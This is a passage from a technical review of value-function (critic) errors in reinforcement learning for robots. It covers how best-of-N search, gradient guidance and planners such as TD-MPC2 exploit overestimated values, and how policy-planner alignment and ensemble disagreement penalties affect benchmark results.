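The assumption about ε is harder to satisfy for a critic than for a reward model, though. A reward model can learn from people's judgements of the reference policy's own answers, and more judgements make it more accurate. A critic usually learns from targets that contain its own estimates, so more data doesn't necessarily remove its errors. The critic may also be much less accurate in the new states that best-of-N selection leads to.

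The theorems also cover only one decision, but a robot makes hundreds, and small losses add up. With γ = 0.99, losing 0.01 at every decision can lower the discounted return by up to 1 over a long episode. In the cube task, that could be enough to turn certain success into certain failure.

Coverage also gets worse as actions gain dimensions. If an action has 25 independent coordinates, each with a 50% chance of being good, the chance that all of them are good is 1 in 2²⁵, so C is 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

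These guarantees do not cover gradient refinement, because a gradient step can reach actions that the policy would almost never produce. A critic can have a tiny average error over the policy's own actions and still be completely wrong about these rare ones.

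## What do inaccurate value functions do in experiments, and what helps?

Zhou and colleagues' work on gradient guidance gives the clearest example of a search exploiting a critic's errors. When they took the critic's gradient at the noisy, half-generated action, the critic scored the finished actions even higher than those from best-of-N. Yet this method succeeded less often than QGF, whose actions had lower scores.

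To find out why, they measured how far each gradient method's actions were from the best-of-N action and from the nearest action in the dataset. Actions guided by the noisy-action gradient were the furthest from both. The critic's score for these actions went up while success went down, so the critic must have overestimated these unfamiliar actions. A gradient pointing in the wrong direction would normally have lowered the score.

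Among the other gradient methods, higher critic scores roughly corresponded to better performance. A critic's score is therefore a reasonable guide to performance only for methods that stay near the data.

### Weaker critics and stronger guidance

QGF succeeded less often on some tasks when Zhou and colleagues cut the critic's training data to a half and then a quarter, but the same cuts to the policy's data had little effect. A critic can correct the policy's poor proposals if it is accurate, but otherwise it pushes even good ones in the wrong direction.

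Too large a guidance weight pushes actions outside the range of the data, and the best weight ranged from 0.02 on Puzzle-4x4 to 0.12 on Scene. With best-of-N selection among the guided actions, the best weights were 3 to 12.5 times smaller. That makes sense if both steps rely on the same limited set of trustworthy critic scores, so that more selection leaves less room for guidance.

These weights were chosen by trying them on two of the five tasks in each environment. The critic's score can't be used to choose them, so a robot with only a fixed dataset would need some real attempts to find a safe setting.

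A better critic also helped. QGF improved greatly when its IQL critic was replaced with one trained on a QAM policy's actions, a kind of training IQL was designed to avoid. The new critic also averaged ten networks, whereas the IQL critic took the lower score of two. The test therefore shows that a more cautious critic isn't always better, but not which change mattered.

### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

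Planners have the same problem with the terminal value. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value that TD-MPC2's critic predicts at the start of an episode with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy acted alone. The critic's prediction was 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with four motor commands and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 commands, it was 746% too high on a task with slopes and 2,159% too high on a running task. More training did not appear to eliminate the error in the high-dimensional tasks.

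The largest percentages can be misleading because they divide the error by the return of the policy alone, which can be very small and isn't what the agent earns when it plans. On the same running task, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's policy earned a return of only 8 by itself, while the planner earned 136.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing values with the returns of whichever controller chose the actions. When a planner chose the actions for MR.Q, an agent that normally acts with its policy alone, overestimation appeared in nearly every environment and performance got worse. TD-MPC2 overestimated considerably less than this modified agent, but its error was still high on several tasks, including one dog task and one humanoid task. Overestimation therefore does occur, though it is probably smaller than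 the 2,159% figure suggests.

Lin and colleagues trace the error to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. Suppose the policy would shove the cube towards the edge of the table, and the critic overrates that shove. The planner simulates the next few steps, predicts that the cube will fall and chooses a safer push, so only the safer push enters the recorded data. But the critic's training targets use the policy's next action, so they keep including the shove's inflated value, and the data contains no outcome that would correct it. An agent that followed its critic greedily would try the shove and learn from the fall.

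Their theory also implies that the error can build up, because errors in the critic widen the gap between planner and policy, which makes the policy's actions even rarer in the data. Their bound is very loose, as they acknowledge. With a horizon of three and γ = 0.99, it allows the gap to grow about 66-fold with each round of policy improvement, so it doesn't show that the error actually accumulates.

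More direct evidence comes from an experiment on the humanoid running task. With a one-step horizon, the value error grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With a three-step horizon, it grew faster at first and then slowed, and the agent ended up with higher returns. The longer horizon thus seems to have limited the error on this task without removing it.

### How a critic can be both too high and too low

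When Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on Dog Run, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated early in training and underestimated by the end, and the gap was smaller than Lin and colleagues had found. They then tested the critic on a much stronger policy from BMPC, an agent that learns by imitating its planner. The critic underestimated that policy's returns, although it was quite accurate for episodes with low returns.

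The two findings are compatible because they compare the critic with different policies. Suppose the critic values a state at 300, its own policy would earn 100 from there, and a stronger policy would earn 600. The critic's estimate is then three times what its own policy would earn and half what the stronger one would. The critic can also make opposite errors on different actions, such as overrating an unrecorded stumble and underrating a fast gait that the agent has never managed.

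The change from overestimation to underestimation during training still needs explaining. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the cause may be more complicated than a steady upward bias, but they studied only one task in this detail.

In one test, they trained a version of TD-MPC2 without a planner. Its critic had only small errors on its own weak policy, but on BMPC's policy it gave nearly the same low value to every episode, good or bad. A critic can therefore look accurate in the usual test on its own policy and still be unable to rank the better actions that run-time search is supposed to find.

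### Training the policy towards the planner

If the mismatch causes the errors, making the policy act more like the planner should reduce them. Lin and colleagues add one term to the objective that TD-MPC2's policy maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\right]$$

Here μ is the planner's final distribution over actions when it acted in state s. The agent stores μ with each recorded step. The new term rewards the policy for choosing actions the planner would have chosen, and the α term keeps the policy somewhat random. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and does not change the planner.

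The critic's values came much closer to the actual returns on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured the error. The average return on HumanoidBench more than doubled, excluding the Reach task because its scale is different. The average on seven DeepMind Control tasks rose only slightly, with clear gains for the dog and little change for the humanoid. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues later ran the method, it beat TD-MPC2's published scores on 12 of 13 HumanoidBench tasks, but it trained for three million steps and TD-MPC2 for only two million.

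The strength of the new term hardly mattered on Dog Trot and the humanoid running task, where β = 0.05 did about as well as β = 1. A version whose policy only imitated the planner, without using the critic, did about as well too. Most of the benefit on these two tasks therefore came from keeping the policy's actions close to the data, and the policy didn't need to be trained for high critic scores. The planner can still improve on an imitating policy because it does its own search.

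*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that imitating stored actions slows the policy's learning, because the planner improves during training and its old actions go out of date. BMPC solves this by planning again from stored states, but the new plans may contain actions on which the world model and critic have had little training. *EfficientTDMPC* also replans, but subtracts a penalty for uncertain return estimates, so the policy learns from recent plans that stay fairly close to the training data.

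A policy trained constantly to imitate the planner may still fail to match it. If the planner sometimes steps left around an obstacle and sometimes right, a policy that outputs a single normal distribution can't copy it. *DPMPC* (2026) reports large value errors throughout training for two methods with such policies, BMPC and BOOM, which trains the policy to make the planner's actions more likely. These errors temper Spieler and Behnke's more favourable result for BMPC, whose value errors on Dog Run were lower than TD-MPC2's. To address the problem, *DPMPC* uses a diffusion policy.

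Another way to keep a search near the data is to train the critic to give low scores to unfamiliar actions. Lin and colleagues advise against this for planners that are still learning, because it lowers scores generally and reduces exploration. This is their intuition, which they didn't test. The objection matters less for a robot that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, because it doesn't explore. In the V-GPS experiments, a critic trained this way kept working with far more sampled actions than an IQL critic did.

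### Taking a pessimistic view of several critics

Training several critics from different random starting weights gives a rough measure of how much to trust a score. Their scores tend to be similar for actions that are common in the data and to differ for other actions. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) shows a wider spread of scores for out-of-distribution actions.

The simplest way to use the spread is to take the lowest score. If N critics' scores for an action behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one is on average

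$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i Q_i\right] = m - m_N\,\sigma$$

where m_N is the same factor that gives the gain from best-of-N with a perfect ranker. It is 0.56 for two critics and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose critics' scores for a familiar push have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while their scores for an unfamiliar shove have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Choosing by the average score would select the shove. With two critics, the lowest score averages 0.69 for both actions. With ten, it averages 0.67 for the push and 0.49 for the shove, so choosing by the lowest score would usually select the push. Adding critics therefore makes the choice more cautious as well as less noisy.

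Large ensembles take a lot of computation. EDAC, a 2021 method, needs fewer critics because it adds a training term that makes them differ more.

An adjustable alternative is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. *QPILOTS* does this when it guides a flow policy:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(s,a) - \rho\,\operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s,a)$$

When ρ is above 0, the gradient of this score points partly towards actions with a higher average score and partly towards actions on which the critics agree. Guidance can then move actions back out of an unfamiliar region even if the average score keeps rising there.

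Pessimism can also penalize good actions that are rare, because the critics disagree about those too. If demonstrators seldom pushed firmly, a firm push gets a large deduction even if it works better. How much pessimism helps also varies between tasks. In their harder goal-reaching tests, Zhou and colleagues used the lower of two critics' scores for rearranging cubes, but the average for the puzzles.

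### Penalising disagreement during planning

A planner can apply the same idea when it scores plans. Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC computes an uncertainty u at each state of a simulated plan and subtracts 0.01 × u from the plan's score. Here, u is the mean of the critics' values multiplied by their standard deviation. If the critics average 50 at a state with a standard deviation of 5, that state lowers the plan's score by 2.5.

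The penalty made little difference to Dream-MPC when BMPC's networks were already trained. Removing it lowered the average return by 1% to 3% on Acrobot, Humanoid Run and Reach, which is within the variation between runs. On Button Press, success was higher without the penalty. The penalty mattered more when the planner also chose actions during training.

Spieler and Behnke also added the penalty to the ordinary MPPI planner of trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents. The table gives average results, with Reach listed separately from the other seven HumanoidBench tasks.

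| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (% success) | 67 | 62 | 58 | 67 |
| HumanoidBench without Reach (return) | 150 | 133 | 289 | 370 |
| Reach (return) | 5,037 | 399 | 4,125 | 2,279 |

The penalty raised BMPC's average on the seven HumanoidBench tasks by 28%, but it didn't help TD-MPC2 in any of the four rows. If the penalty worked mainly by correcting value errors, TD-MPC2 should have gained more, since its errors on Dog Run were larger.

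The collapse on Reach may come from the way u is defined. Suppose the critics' mean is about m and their standard deviation about σ at all four states of a three-step plan. The terminal value adds 0.97m to the score, and the four penalties together subtract 0.04mσ. Once σ exceeds about 24, a plan with a higher mean value gets a lower score, so the planner selects plans with bad outcomes. Returns on Reach run into the thousands, so a σ that large is plausible. Dream-MPC used the same penalty on Reach without harm, perhaps because its five plans stay close to the policy's proposals and include few bad ones.

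PL-MPC, the method that Boyalakuntla and colleagues built on TD-M(PC)², uses a penalty without this problem. It subtracts ηu from the terminal value only, where u is the standard deviation across the critics. The factor η lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends on how u compares with its values in recent planning. When u is at its recent average, η is 0.25. If that average is 4 with a typical variation of 2, then u = 8 gives η = 0.44 and a penalty of 3.5. Doubling every reward doubles the penalty.

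PL-MPC raised the return from 98 to 387 on balance-hard, where a humanoid stands on a board that rests on a moving ball, and from 199 to 466 on a hurdling task. But PL-MPC makes two other changes. The critic's targets include up to three steps of reward, and the policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly if they came from high-return episodes. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore trained versions that each had one change removed. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return over three seeds, with the success rate in brackets.

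| Version | Balance-hard | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)², none of the changes | 98 ± 18 (0%) | 199 ± 13 (0%) |
| PL-MPC, all three changes | 387 ± 255 (19%) | 466 ± 200 (19%) |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 206 ± 63 (0%) | 296 ± 21 (0%) |
| Without multi-step targets | 186 ± 51 (0%) | 530 ± 275 (47%) |
| Without return-weighted imitation | 272 ± 221 (15%) | 231 ± 72 (0%) |

Removing the penalty lowered the average return by 181 on balance-hard and 170 on hurdle, and no seed succeeded at either task without it. Only one other change hurt performance on both tasks when removed, and removing multi-step targets improved performance on hurdle.

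This evidence is encouraging but weak. The full method averaged 19% success on both balance-hard and hurdle, but on each task nearly all the successes came from one of three runs, which succeeded in 50.9% of episodes on balance-hard and 58.0% on hurdle. The agents also planned with the penalty throughout training, which affected the data they collected. The penalty's effect on an agent that has finished training could be much smaller, as it was for Dream-MPC.

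On the 13 HumanoidBench tasks, PL-MPC did better than TD-M(PC)² on eight and worse on five. It fell furthest behind on running (658 against 852) and one of the sitting tasks (635 against 821). On a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut, it succeeded in 40 of 61 attempts, compared with 33 of 61. That difference could easily be chance, and it again reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

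### When the critics agree and are wrong

All these penalties rely on critics disagreeing where they are wrong. Spieler and Behnke tested this on Dog Run with a BMPC agent that had five critics. They ranked episodes by disagreement, by value error and by return, then computed the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| Action chosen by | Disagreement and value error | Disagreement and return |
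|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.68 | −0.93 |
| MPPI | 0.68 | −0.88 |
| Dream-MPC | 0.46 | −0.80 |

Disagreement among the critics was a much better sign of a bad episode than of a wrong value estimate. The direction of causation is also unclear. High disagreement may reflect states where the critics mislead the planner, but critics would also disagree about a dog that has fallen over, whatever caused the fall, because its position is unusual. Dream-MPC's penalty relies on the link between disagreement and error, which was the weakest of the three links.

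Critics can make the same error because they learn from the same data and usually have the same design. If ten critics all score the shove off the table at 0.95, the lowest score is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0, so none of the penalties has any effect. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore describe disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the critic's error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, similarly warns against treating disagreement as a complete measure of abnormality.

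Narrow data makes critics more likely to share errors. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that relies more on imitation when its critics disagree. The method struggled on hopping tasks whose data came wholly or partly from an expert, because the critics were overconfident about actions outside that narrow range. Robot demonstrations are often similarly narrow. Making the critics more diverse, as EDAC does, can help in these cases, but the paper notes that it lowers performance on other datasets and takes more computation.
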